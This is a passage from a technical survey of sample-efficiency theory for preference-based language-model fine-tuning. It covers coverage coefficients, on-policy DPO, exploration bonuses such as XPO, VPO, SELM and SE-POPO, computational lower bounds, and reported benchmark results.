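If R = 10 and ε = 0.1, and constants are left out, a coefficient of one million gives an offline bound of 100 million pairs and an on-policy bound of about 4.6 million. With a coefficient of 50, the offline bound is 5,000 and the on-policy bound is 10,000, so the theorems show no advantage for on-policy learning. They show one only if C(R) is well above R², which happens in the worst case because C(R) can grow exponentially with R.

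A policy can be good even when its parameter error isn't small. The shortfall in J_β equals β · KL(π̂ ‖ π*_β), and Kim and colleagues show that this divergence is at most the squared parameter error. An error of 0.3 at β = 0.1 therefore lowers net value by at most 0.009. At that accuracy 1/ε² is only about 11, so most of the theoretical gain comes at higher accuracies than many applications would need.

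### When to buy the labels

Using batches of equal size can waste labels, because the number of labels needed to shrink the distance by a fixed factor changes during training. This number is proportional to C(r)/r², which is large at the start, when coverage is bad, falls as the policy approaches the optimum, and rises again when high precision is required.

Kim and colleagues therefore analyse a schedule that starts with a large batch, continues with exponentially shrinking ones and ends with another large one. If C(r) grows faster than r² by some power of r, the total number of labelled samples is roughly the number in the first and last batches. The number of rounds is then about ln R, whatever the target accuracy.

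In the two-response example, cutting the second batch from 500,000 pairs to 25,000 raises the final error only from 0.0050 to about 0.0055. The second batch only has to produce a policy with good coverage for the last batch.

### What the proof assumes

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Policies are linear in fixed features | Coverage may not improve as the average error falls |
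| The class contains the regularized optimum | An extra error remains, however many labels the learner collects |
| Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward | The policy converges to the labeller's preferences |
| β is of order 1/R | The sample size gains a factor of e^(4βR) |
| The optimum's responses vary along every feature direction | Some weights are hard or impossible to learn |
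| C(r) grows regularly with r | The learner can use a larger, regular upper bound such as e^(2r) |

The analysis relies heavily on linearity, which ensures that policies with similar weights give similar probabilities to every response. This isn't guaranteed for general classes of policies, so when Kim and colleagues extend their analysis to them, they have to assume that the coefficient has a well-behaved upper bound. Fine-tuning a language model also changes its features, which are fixed in the linear model.

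The condition on β in effect limits the size of the rewards. Reward differences can be as large as 2βR, and large differences take many labels to measure, as in the guarantee for χPO. The factor e^(4βR) is about 55 when βR = 1 and 485 million when βR = 5. For larger rewards, Kim and colleagues still prove an advantage over offline learning, but only when β is below about ¼ and the target error is very small.

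The constants are also very conservative. In the two-response example, with a 5 per cent chance of failure, the theorem as written needs about 16 billion pairs per round, while the direct estimate above used 500,000. For this reason, and because a trainer wouldn't know C(R) in advance, the theorem is more useful for showing how the number of pairs needed depends on coverage and accuracy than for choosing a batch size.

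### Keeping the same target

The guarantee also needs every update to use the original base policy in its penalty. Suppose that each round instead penalizes movement from the previous policy. If every round solves its problem exactly, the result after K rounds is

π_K(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(K · r(x,y)/β).

After K rounds, the policy is the regularized optimum for a penalty of β/K. In the two-response example, one round gives the excellent response a probability of 0.688, and two rounds give 0.99998. With more rounds, the policy collapses onto the response with the highest reward. Xiong and colleagues likewise note that when a method resets the reference policy in each round, each step is small but the penalty eventually stops mattering.

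This matters for REBEL, which scores both responses with a reward model and trains the policy's log-ratios to match the difference in scores. REBEL regularizes to the previous policy. Kim and colleagues propose "reward calibration", which subtracts the reward that the current policy has already learned so that each round trains only on the remainder.

Numerical scores can also reduce the number of labels needed. A sampled preference contains random noise even if the underlying reward is exact, whereas a reward model can directly give the difference in reward between two responses. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining error then falls like 1/n, compared with 1/√n for sampled preferences. The reward model's own error doesn't go away, so faster convergence helps only if its scores are accurate.

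### A designed batch that removes the coverage coefficient

Poor coverage hurts on-policy DPO in its first batch, which contains only samples from the base policy. Kim and colleagues avoid this by drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution that they compute before training, and the other half from the current policy.

The fixed distribution comes from optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics. A G-optimal design is a choice of which inputs to measure that minimizes the largest variance of any prediction. A theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows that with d features and suitable scaling, this largest variance equals d, however rare any input was originally.

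Comparisons show only differences between responses to the same prompt, so the design needs an extra step. For each prompt, the method first finds a distribution over responses that works well for features measured relative to their average. It then solves a second design problem to decide how often to use each prompt. The resulting variance is at most d². Kim and colleagues leave open whether a better choice of prompts could reduce this to order d.

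Two rounds are then enough. The designed half of the first batch makes the estimated score of every response reasonably accurate, even for responses the base policy almost never gives, so the policy fitted to that batch has a bounded density ratio to the optimum. Half the responses in the second batch come from this policy, so the second batch covers the optimum well. With β of order 1/R and a target error ε below about 1/d, each batch needs about dR²/ε² pairs, and neither C(R) nor λ appears in the bound.

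In the two-response example, the design samples each response half the time. A first batch of 500,000 pairs, drawn equally from this distribution and the base policy, would be enough to estimate the reward gap to within about 0.005. On-policy DPO needed three batches to reach that accuracy.

The method is much harder to apply to a language model. Computing the design requires the features of every possible response to every prompt, and the labeller may have to judge texts that no model would normally write. A trainer could build a design from a finite pool of generated candidates, but the guarantee would apply only to that pool. Exploration bonuses instead encourage the model to produce informative responses during training.

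### Does a better policy always cover the optimum better?

The recursion relates coverage to distance in feature space. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, by Huang, Li and colleagues, relates it directly to the quality of the policy. For rewards between 0 and R_max, and for policies whose log-ratios to π_ref stay between −R_max/β and R_max/β, they prove that

C_avg(π*_β) ≤ 1 + κ · (J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π))/β,

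where the responses now come from π. A policy with no shortfall therefore has a coefficient of 1.

The proof bounds one divergence in terms of another. The shortfall divided by β is KL(π ‖ π*_β), and the average coverage coefficient minus one is the χ² divergence of π*_β from π. When the ratio π*_β/π is at most M, the χ² divergence is at most (M − 1)²/(M − 1 − ln M) times the KL divergence. The limits on the log-ratios give M = e^(2R_max/β), and substituting this into the factor gives κ.

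The result depends on regularization. Suppose one response has reward 1 and another has reward 0.999. Without a KL penalty, a policy that always gives the second response is almost optimal, but its data never include the first, so the coverage coefficient is infinite. With a penalty, a policy that always gives the same response cannot be optimal.

But the bound is extremely loose at small β. For R_max = 1, κ is about 9.3 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.1. For the base policy in the two-response example at β = 0.1, the bound on the average coefficient is about 560 million, but the actual value is about 4,730. At this β, the theorem guarantees a coefficient below 2 only if the policy is almost optimal, with a shortfall of less than about 2 × 10^−10. A higher-value policy may well cover the optimum better in practice, even when the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

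Huang, Li and colleagues use the bound to study data from an online learner whose average shortfall tends to zero. As the data accumulate, their coverage of the optimum approaches 1. A pessimistic offline method trained on these data then has a shortfall of order 1/√T after T comparisons, with no factor for the number of possible responses. But this holds only once the average shortfall is small enough to cancel κ. At β = 0.1, even an average shortfall of exactly 1/√T would not be that small until about 2 × 10^19 comparisons. The learner also has to find good responses first, and the example they give for this stage uses an exploration bonus.

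They suggest estimating how often each possible sampling policy beats the current model, as an easier way to compare the policies. They prove that a policy that nearly always loses to a near-optimal one must cover the optimum badly. The converse doesn't hold, so win rates can rule out poor samplers but can't show that a sampler is good.

### Why greedy sampling can be enough

The logarithmic bound in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* holds even if coverage doesn't improve. It relies on the cap from regularization and on drawing one response in every pair from π_ref.

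The shortfall from acting on an estimated reward is again at most 1/β times the squared reward error, averaged over responses from some candidate for the optimal policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, that average is at most e^(1/β) times the average over the base policy's responses, which the comparisons already limit. The learner can therefore use its reward estimates without raising them for uncertain responses.

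The exponential factor acts as the coverage coefficient, and the analysis includes it at every stage. In the analysis by Kim and colleagues, the coefficient shrinks after the first successful batch. Under both results, learning still takes more samples when the starting model has poor coverage.

The paper's simulations compare greedy sampling with methods that favour uncertain responses, using six possible responses and β = 1. Greedy sampling performed about as well as the other methods, though its total shortfall became slightly larger over the rounds. But the simulations don't test the small values of β for which the theory predicts problems. The factor e^(1/β) is only 2.7 at β = 1, compared with about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

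### What happened with language models

Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on general chat, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.05. In each round, the current model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a fixed reward model chose between them. The offline version made three passes over a fixed data set. AlpacaEval 2.0 compared the trained models' responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

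| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.0% | 31.4% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% | 41.2% |
| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4% | 43.5% |

The on-policy model improved in every round and finished 4.1 points ahead of offline DPO on the length-controlled measure. Offline DPO had gained 9.3 points over the base model, so most of the total improvement didn't require new samples. After two rounds, the on-policy model was still slightly behind offline DPO on the raw win rate. The two methods scored similarly on six academic benchmarks, and offline DPO did better on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, at 57.2 against 55.5.

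These figures are comparable only within the experiment, because Song and colleagues' length-controlled win rate for the same starting model was six points lower. The chat results also have no error bars.

A related method that uses the reward model's scores as soft preference labels gained more from new samples. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 36.5 per cent offline to 44.0 after three on-policy rounds. REBEL peaked at 43.8 after three rounds and fell to 42.9 after five, while the version with reward calibration kept improving, reaching 44.1. REBEL's decline fits the prediction that its target drifts, but a difference of about one point is weak evidence.

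The TL;DR experiment has a closer control. Kim and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model for five on-policy rounds with β = 0.1, using a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model to label the samples. The offline run made five passes over the first round's data, so both runs started with the same comparisons. Averaged over five runs, on-policy DPO ended with a much higher reward and a much higher win rate as judged by GPT-5 mini. Offline DPO levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

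By the end, though, the on-policy run had used five times as many labelled pairs as the offline run. A direct test of the theory would give the offline learner the same number of pairs, all sampled from the base policy. Without that comparison, the result shows that new labels are better than repeated passes over old ones, but not how much of the gain comes from sampling the updated model. Kim and colleagues also didn't report how coverage changed during training.

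Xiong and colleagues held the number of labels fixed when they fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The offline learner received 77,000 comparisons of samples from the initial model, while the iterative learner began with 25,000 of these and collected its other 52,000 during training. They report that their iterative methods clearly outperformed offline DPO, which suggests that the source of the samples matters as well as their number.

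All these experiments used a reward model instead of human labellers. New labels were therefore cheap and consistent, but they could only train the policy towards responses that the reward model already scored highly. Human labellers would make each additional round more expensive, but they could also correct mistakes that a fixed reward model would repeat.

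## Can deliberate exploration replace coverage?

With deliberate exploration, the number of labels needed can avoid depending on how well the base policy covers good responses, provided that responses share features or something else restricts the class of policies. On-policy DPO still depends on this coverage. Kim and colleagues' designed batch avoids the dependence but is hard to compute for a language model.

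Most exploration methods rely on optimism, which means the learner acts on the most favourable estimate of the rewards that still fits the data. The learner then either gets a high reward or collects new labels that contradict the estimate, which it discards. An optimistic learner therefore scores an untested response generously, whereas a pessimistic learner would lower its score.

In simple problems, a learner can add an uncertainty bonus to each estimated reward. This is hard with a language model because constructing confidence intervals for neural networks is extremely difficult, as Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024) note in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. The methods below implement optimism without estimating uncertainty.

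### One extra term in DPO

Xie and colleagues call their method exploratory preference optimization (XPO). In each round, the current policy writes a response y, the base policy writes a response ỹ, and a labeller compares them. The next policy minimizes

(sum of the DPO losses on all pairs so far) + α · Σᵢ log π(ỹᵢ|xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the base policy's responses so far and α sets the strength of the optimism. With α = 0 this is online DPO, apart from the source of the second response. A positive α rewards a policy for giving the base policy's usual responses less often, as long as it still fits the labels.

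To see why this is optimism, recall that β log Z(x), the best net value anyone could achieve under r, equals r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for every response when π is the optimal policy for r. If we set the average reward of the base policy's responses to zero, then averaging over those responses gives

best net value under π's implicit reward = −β · E_{ỹ∼π_ref}[ log(π(ỹ|x)/π_ref(ỹ|x)) ].

Lowering log π on base responses thus selects a reward function with a larger predicted gain over the base policy. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, the predicted gain is 0 for the base policy and about 0.116 for the regularized optimum.

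The extra term resolves the hard case for passive exploration. In that case, online DPO at β = 0.01 could stay at the base policy for 134,000 rounds because the two candidate policies were tied. The ordinary response has a log-probability of about −37.5 under the optimal policy and almost 0 under the base policy, so any positive α breaks the tie in favour of the optimal policy. In the second round, the optimal policy generates the better response and the base policy generates the ordinary one, so the label is informative.

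That label favours the wrong response 38 per cent of the time, and when it does, the optimum's DPO loss rises to 0.281 above the base policy's. With α = 0.001, the learner then returns to the base policy. But the bonus offsets another 0.0375 of the optimum's loss each round, so by the eighth base response the learner tries the optimum again. If the rare response were really worse by ½, each comparison would raise the optimistic candidate's loss relative to the base policy's by 0.092 on average. That is more than the bonus offsets, so the labels would eventually rule the candidate out, provided α was below about 0.0025.

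### Why one response comes from the base policy

Xie and colleagues split a policy's shortfall into two parts. For any policy π with implicit reward r̂_π,

J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π) = β · E_{ỹ∼π_ref}[ log π(ỹ) − log π*_β(ỹ) ] + E_{y∼π, ỹ∼π_ref}[ (r̂_π(y) − r̂_π(ỹ)) − (r(y) − r(ỹ)) ].

The first part is negative when the policy's predicted value exceeds the value the true optimum achieves, and the bonus keeps this part small. The second is the error in the predicted reward gap between one response from π and one from the base policy. XPO labels pairs of this kind, so the labels measure this error. It also uses the base policy's responses to compute the bonus.

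The guarantee holds if the second responses come from any fixed source, not just the base policy, and it also holds for some changing sources, such as a random mixture of all earlier policies. The proof requires a common point of comparison, which a pair drawn entirely from the current policy doesn't provide.

### Coverability

The labeled pairs come from earlier policies, but the error that matters is on the current policy's responses. A policy can fit the old pairs well and still be wrong about its own responses if earlier policies rarely produced them. The theorem therefore needs a bound on how often the learner can encounter substantially new responses.

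Xie and colleagues do this with coverability. For a class of policies Π, it is

C_cov(Π) = the minimum, over all distributions μ, of the largest ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) for any policy in Π and any response.

All-policy coverage requires the base policy to cover every policy in the class Π, while coverability requires only that some single distribution μ could do so. The learner never has to find μ. For one prompt, the best μ gives each response a probability proportional to the highest probability that any policy in Π gives it, and C_cov is the sum of those highest probabilities over all responses.

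| Policy class | All-policy coverage by π_ref | Coverability |
|---|---|---|
| π_ref and π*_β, two-response example, β = 0.1 | about 6,880 | 1.69 |
| Every policy on the two responses | 10,000 | 2 |
| Every policy on 100-token texts | at least about 10^470 | about 10^470 |

The theorem assumes that Π contains π*_β and that every implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) lies between −V and V. After T labelled pairs, the best policy XPO has produced has a shortfall in J_β of at most a constant times

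(V + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √( C_cov(Π) · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T ).

Ignoring logarithms of T, reducing the shortfall to ε therefore takes about C_cov · (V + R_max)² · e^(4R_max) · log|Π| / ε² labels. This expression contains neither the base policy's coverage coefficient nor exp(1/β). A trainer can also obtain a guarantee for plain expected reward by letting β shrink as labels accumulate.

For linear softmax policies with d features, the number of labels is of order d²/ε², times the factors for the reward range. One factor of d comes from a bound on how often a policy that fits the old pairs can be badly wrong about new ones. The other comes from log|Π|, which measures how hard it is to choose among the policies. The d² term does not depend on how many responses the model can write. With 100 features, it is 10,000 even if there are 10^470 possible responses.

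Shared features make this possible because a label on one response changes the estimates for many others. If A responses to a prompt are unrelated, each needs its own feature, and the bound becomes A²/ε². Any method needs more labels as A grows in this case. Suppose one response is good and the rest are equally poor. Learning that one response is poor doesn't help identify the good one among the others, so any learner has to try about half of them on average. An optimistic learner tries untested responses, but it can't rank them without some structure.

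The theorem also assumes that the learner minimizes the objective exactly. The extra term makes the objective non-convex even for linear softmax policies, and Xie and colleagues expect it to get harder to minimize as β approaches zero, where exploration matters most.

### Two close relatives

Mei and colleagues independently derived nearly the same term. Their value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO) adds the best achievable net value to the reward-fitting objective. Comparisons don't determine the reward's absolute level, so VPO requires the reward to average zero under a chosen calibration policy, π_cal. The bonus then lowers log π on responses from π_cal. It matches XPO's bonus when π_cal = π_ref. Reversing its sign gives the supervised term that other papers add to DPO for pessimism.

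VPO draws both responses from the current policy, and its guarantee is much weaker. With d reward features and a weight vector of length at most C, the total shortfall over T rounds is of order

exp(2C + C/β) · √(κdT), where κ is the largest value of π_cal/π_ref.

For C = 1, the exponential is about 163,000 at β = 0.1 and 3.6 billion at β = 0.05. It probably comes from the sampling, because the current policy's pairs have to determine the rewards of responses from π_cal, which the current policy may almost never write. Regularization caps the ratio π_ref/π at exp(2C/β), whose square root is the factor exp(C/β).

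For the first 100 iterations of simulations with 10 and 50 possible responses, VPO did slightly worse than a learner without a bonus. After that it did better, if α was well chosen. These tests used β = 1 and β = 5, values at which passive exploration isn't expected to fail.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) derive the same bonus slightly differently in *Self-Exploring Language Models*. Their method, SELM, favours reward functions under which some policy could greatly outscore the base policy, after subtracting the KL penalty. Their bound for linear softmax policies also depends on the number of features, d, instead of the number of responses. As written, though, it contains exp(R), where R limits log(π/π_ref) rather than β log(π/π_ref). In the two-response example at β = 0.1, R must be at least ln(6,880), so the bound still depends on the coverage coefficient through exp(R). The proof follows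 XPO's, which suggests that stating the assumption differently would avoid this.

The implementation of SELM also departs from the theory. It resets the reference policy after each round, and it ranks a new response from the model together with the two already in a fixed preference data set.

### Can a bonus favour familiar responses?

Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that the theory behind these bonuses fails to produce optimism. Their criterion is that a bonus should raise a response's probability more strongly the less often the sampling policy produces it. They examine the bonus "best achievable net value under r", with no condition on the level of r.

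With the usual KL penalty, this bonus doesn't affect which policy the learner chooses, because it is constant. If we write the reward as β log(π/π_ref), the highest value it can achieve after subtracting the penalty is β times the logarithm of the sum of π's probabilities, which is β · log 1 = 0 for every policy π. For other penalties, such as the reversed KL divergence, Li and colleagues show that the bonus is counterproductive because it pulls the policy back toward the base policy.

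Their remedy is a family of bonuses that average a decreasing function of π(y|x) over the base policy's responses. Under the KL penalty, they test −π, 1/π and arctanh(1 − π). They prove that the family meets their criterion, but this proof does not bound the number of labels. They also show that the terms XPO, SELM and VPO actually use belong to the same family, with XPO using −log π.

The objection therefore applies to a formula that XPO, SELM and VPO don't optimize. Li and colleagues attribute the success of the earlier methods to approximations and adaptations. But VPO's calibration step is exact. It fixes the level of the reward, so the bonus is no longer constant. SELM does something similar by subtracting the reward of a base response. XPO's theorem applies directly to the term in its objective. The objection is stronger for trainers who use a divergence other than KL, since the earlier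 derivations don't cover that case.

### When one response nearly always wins

The number of labels XPO needs still grows like e^(4R_max), the same factor as in the guarantee for χPO. This factor arises because comparing very unequal responses reveals little, not because of the base policy's coverage. The information in one label about a reward gap g is σ(g)(1 − σ(g)), which is 0.25 for equal responses, 0.0066 for a gap of 5 and 0.000045 for a gap of 10. At a gap of 10, about 5,500 labels give as much information as one comparison of equal responses.

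Drawing the second response from the base policy makes this worse as the current policy improves, because once the current policy nearly always wins, the labels hardly distinguish a good response from an excellent one. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that online learning can avoid the exponential factor, which Xie and colleagues had regarded as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

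Their method, SE-POPO, changes two things. The bonus is the policy's predicted probability of beating its opponent, the policy that generates the second responses. This makes the learner optimistic about win rates, which lie between 0 and 1, rather than about rewards. The opponent also changes during training. SE-POPO trains against the base policy for T rounds, makes the resulting policy the new opponent, and repeats this about R_max times.

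Each interval needs to gain only a constant amount of reward. Suppose the best response has a reward 10 above the base policy's responses, and training always ends with a win rate 5 percentage points below the best possible. If we assume that all of a policy's responses are equally good, the gap closes as follows.

| Interval | Best response's win rate against the opponent | Gap to the best response afterwards |
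|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% | 7.1 |
| 2 | 99.91% | 4.1 |
| 3 | 98.4% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 81.4% | 0.3 |

If the base policy were always the opponent, getting within 0.3 of the best response would require estimating win rates to within about 0.0016 percentage points.

The final step of the proof converts win rates back into rewards. If a response y is at most 1 better than the opponent's response y′, then its shortfall in reward against the best response y* is at most

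20 · R_max · [ P(y* ≻ y′) − P(y ≻ y′) ].

The opponent therefore has to improve until this condition holds, which is the purpose of the intervals. The total number of samples is of order d · R_max⁷ · log|Π|/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For R_max = 10, R_max⁷ is 10 million, while e^(4R_max) is about 2 × 10^17.

In this bound, d is the number of features of a response pair in which the win probability is linear. Assuming this is stronger than assuming a linear reward, though Chen and colleagues extend the result to a more general measure of complexity. The bound also depends on the base policy through β times the KL divergence of the best policy from π_ref. For a single best response, the divergence is 9.2 if its base probability is 0.0001 and about 1,080 if it is 10^−470. Coverage therefore enters the bound only through its logarithm, and the theorem makes this term negligible by letting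 β shrink faster than 1/√T.

Computing the full bonus requires new samples from the policy at every training step, which was too slow in practice. Chen and colleagues drop the part that depends on those samples and maximize the average of σ(−β log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x))) over the opponent's responses. They prove that the bound on win rates still holds with a slightly larger KL term. The resulting bonus is close to XPO's, with a sigmoid around it.

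They also tested the choice of opponent by running iterative DPO without any bonus. Between the second and third rounds, the win rate against the base model rose from 87.0 to 91.2 per cent when both responses came from the current policy, and from 86.8 to 89.4 per cent when one came from the base policy. According to the accompanying text, sampling both responses from the current policy also gave a much higher average reward, but the printed third-round rewards show the reverse. The main results list −0.02 for what seems to be the same current-policy run, so the two entries have probably been swapped.

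### Small gains on chat, larger ones on hard mathematics

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds. Each round used a large batch of pairs labelled by a preference model. The comparison run, DPO, differed only in setting α = 0. On AlpacaEval 2.0, XPO was slightly behind after the first round, at 22.1 per cent against 23.3, but ahead after the third. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, XPO finished at 27.2 against 24.9. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, DPO fell slightly from the starting model's 73.5 per cent to 72.9, while XPO rose to 76.0.

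An existing model was trained with a simpler kind of exploration, which samples eight responses and compares the best with the worst. It used four times as many responses as XPO and scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval and 23.1 on Arena-Hard.

The other papers also compare their methods with iterative DPO over three rounds. The table gives the final length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Bonus | Starting model | DPO | With the bonus |
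|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, Xie and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, supervised | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| SELM, Zhang and colleagues | Zephyr 7B | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| SELM, Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 33.2% | 34.7% |
| SE-POPO, Chen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, supervised | 36.1% | 40.1% |
| New bonuses, Li and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, supervised | 25.7% | 24.9% to 28.3% |

Most of the gains are about two points, but Xie and colleagues warn that changing only the random seed can shift win rates by 3 to 4 points. The three experiments that start from a supervised Llama 3 model appear to use the same one, yet their DPO baselines differ by more than 10 points, so the labelling model and other training choices matter far more than the bonus. Zhang and colleagues made a stricter comparison than most by tuning the settings for DPO, reusing them for SELM, and averaging three evaluation runs.

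SE-POPO has the largest gain in the table, and XPO scored 38.2 in the same experiment. But on new prompts of the same kind, with the model that had labelled the training data judging the final responses, SE-POPO won 73.3 per cent of comparisons, XPO 73.0 and DPO 72.4. Chen and colleagues consider this the more meaningful test. The bonus also made responses slightly longer, as expected from a term that lowers the probability of the opponent's texts.

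Li and colleagues ran the earlier methods side by side and measured win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts.

| Starting model | DPO | SELM | XPO | VPO | New bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 78.4% | 77.6% | 79.7% | 78.6% | 79.7% to 81.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, supervised | 73.1% | 74.2% | 72.4% | 71.6% | 74.3% to 75.0% |

None of the three earlier bonuses beat DPO by more than 1.3 points, and each matched or did worse than DPO on at least one model. The new bonuses did better on both models. However, they barely increased the variety of the text, raising the share of distinct four-word sequences in the samples from 84.2 per cent to at most 84.5.

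Chat prompts may be a poor test, because a base model that already gives good answers leaves little to discover. Li and colleagues therefore collected mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed to solve in two attempts, and trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. They gave each model 16 attempts at every test problem. The model trained with DPO solved 57.8 per cent of the competition problems in OlympiadBench at least once, and 23.2 per cent of those from AIME 2025, an American school competition. With the 1/π bonus, the figures were 65.8 and 29.5 per cent.

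These are the largest gains in any of the experiments, and they appear where the theory predicts exploration should help. But failing twice is a weak sign of poor coverage. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, this filter keeps that problem 81 per cent of the time, even though a passive learner would find its answer within a few dozen samples.

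## What does poor coverage cost in computation?

An exploration bonus such as XPO's can keep the number of labels low even when the base policy almost never gives a good response. But a labeller can only judge responses the learner has found, and finding rare ones takes computation. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, poor coverage sets a minimum on this computation for every learner that labels only a small share of all possible responses.

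### Counting samples and labels separately

The learner works with linear softmax policies, written here so that θ contains reward weights:

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(θ · φ(x,y)/β).

The true reward weights, θ*, give the regularized optimum. The learner is given the set of possible responses, but not their features or base probabilities. It can make two kinds of query. A sampling query takes a prompt and weights θ, and returns one response drawn from π_θ along with that response's features. A label query takes a response and returns a score whose average is the true reward.

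The sampling cost is the number of sampling queries, and the label cost is the number of label queries. Every query takes at least one step of computation, so a lower bound on the sampling cost is also a lower bound on the running time. Online DPO labels everything it samples, so its two costs are equal.

Foster and colleagues also define a more restricted learner that can sample only from the base policy. This is closer to what a trainer can do, because a language model can write a response from π_ref one token at a time, but sampling exactly from π_θ involves a normalizing constant that is a sum over every possible text.

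### The hidden response

The lower bound concerns a single prompt with Y possible responses, d features and rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose a learner comes within 1/4 of the best net value, with probability at least 3/4, on every such problem where C_max(π*_β) is at most C. Then it either labels at least Y/8 responses, or draws at least order

min{ exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C }

samples. For full texts, Y is so large that labelling an eighth of the responses is impossible, so only the sampling bound matters.

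In the construction behind this bound, a null response has reward 0 and nearly all of the base probability. One response, hidden at random among the other Y − 1, has reward 1 and base probability ε, which is the larger of 1/C and exp(−1/(2β)). Its feature vector is θ*, a random direction in d dimensions. The remaining responses all have zero features, zero reward and zero base probability.

The learner could label responses at random, but each attempt finds the hidden one with probability only 1/(Y − 1). It could sample from the base policy, which takes about 1/ε draws. It could also guess the weights. If its guess θ has inner product s with θ*, π_θ multiplies the odds of the hidden response by exp(s/β), so with a good guess the learner would find the response almost immediately.

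Good guesses are rare when there are many features, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. With 1,000 features, the magnitude of s is typically about 0.03, which changes the odds by a factor of only about 1.4 when β = 0.1. The chance that s exceeds β is at most exp(−β²d/2), which gives the first term of the bound.

Until the learner draws the hidden response, every sample is the null response and every score is 0. These results would be the same wherever the response was hidden and whatever its features were, so the learner can't use them to choose a better next query.

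The exponent 1/(2β) is half the exponent in the regularization cap because, at the cap, the hidden response would not be worth finding. If the response's base probability is at least exp(−1/(2β)), the penalty is at most 1/2, so the optimum has a net value of at least 1/2.

| β | exp(1/(2β)) | Features needed before guessing weights stops being easier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 148 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | about 22,000 | 8,000 |
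| 0.02 | about 72 billion | 125,000 |

With few features, a learner can guess the weights instead of relying on coverage. The two-response example has a single feature, and at β = 0.1 a learner that guesses θ = 1 draws the excellent response 69 per cent of the time. A learner that can sample only from the base policy needs 10,000 draws on average to see that response once.

### How much would log-probabilities help?

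In Foster and colleagues' framework, the learner sees the features of each sampled response but not its probability. They warn that a similar lower bound may be harder to prove if the learner also sees log-probabilities. In fact, exact log-probabilities would reveal the answer in their own construction. The probability of the null response under π_θ is

π_θ(null) = (1 − ε) / (1 − ε + ε · exp(s/β)),

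so a learner that knows this number can solve for s, the inner product of its guess with θ*. One query to the base policy reveals ε, and one query along each of the d feature directions reveals each coordinate of θ*. The learner can then sample from π*_β and draw the hidden response almost immediately. At β = 0.02, this takes about 125,000 queries instead of billions.

This also explains how XPO can need so few labels on such a problem. Its bonus lowers the log-probability of the base policy's usual responses, and in this construction the weights that make the null response least probable are θ*. If XPO minimized its objective exactly, it would therefore find θ* after seeing only null responses. But for policies of the form π_θ, minimizing the objective requires the learner to compute a normalizing constant dominated by a response it has never seen.

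When a language model defines its probabilities token by token, calculating the log-probability of any text takes little compute, so the lower bound doesn't automatically apply. But when only the base policy is available, the learner can use log-probabilities to tell how rare the hidden response is but not to identify it, so it still has to draw about 1/ε samples or use labels to search through the alternatives.

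### SpannerSampling: draw many, label few

Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, matches the lower bound's dependence on coverage and samples only from the base policy. Its first phase searches for responses whose labels would be informative.

For each prompt, the learner draws many pairs of responses from π_ref. For each pair it computes the difference in features, v = φ(x,y₁) − φ(x,y₂), and an uncertainty

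u(v) = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v), where Σ = λI + the sum of vvᵀ over the pairs already labelled.

The uncertainty u(v) is large when the labelled pairs vary little along the direction v. If u(v) exceeds a threshold ν, the learner has both responses scored, adds the pair to Σ and moves to the next prompt. It discards all other pairs without labelling them.

In the two-response example, only about one pair in 5,000 contains both responses. The rest have v = 0, so the learner never labels them. With λ = 1 and ν = 0.1, it would draw about a million responses and label about 100 mixed pairs before stopping. In the earlier illustration of on-policy DPO, the first round labelled 500,000 pairs to obtain the same number of informative ones.

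The second phase repeats the following steps.

1. Fit reward weights θ̂ by least squares to the score differences in all labelled pairs.
2. Take a new prompt, draw a response ỹ from the base policy and have it scored.
3. Predict how much better any other response y is than ỹ. The prediction is θ̂ · v if u(v) is at most ν, and 0 otherwise.
4. Draw y from the policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(predicted gap/β), have it scored, and add the pair to the data.

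The final policy is one of the policies from these rounds, chosen at random.

SpannerSampling sets the predicted gap to zero for uncertain responses, whereas an optimistic learner would raise its estimates for them. Optimism is unnecessary at this point because the search for new directions already took place in the first phase. A response in an uncertain direction keeps its base probability, apart from the normalizing constant, however high its fitted reward is.

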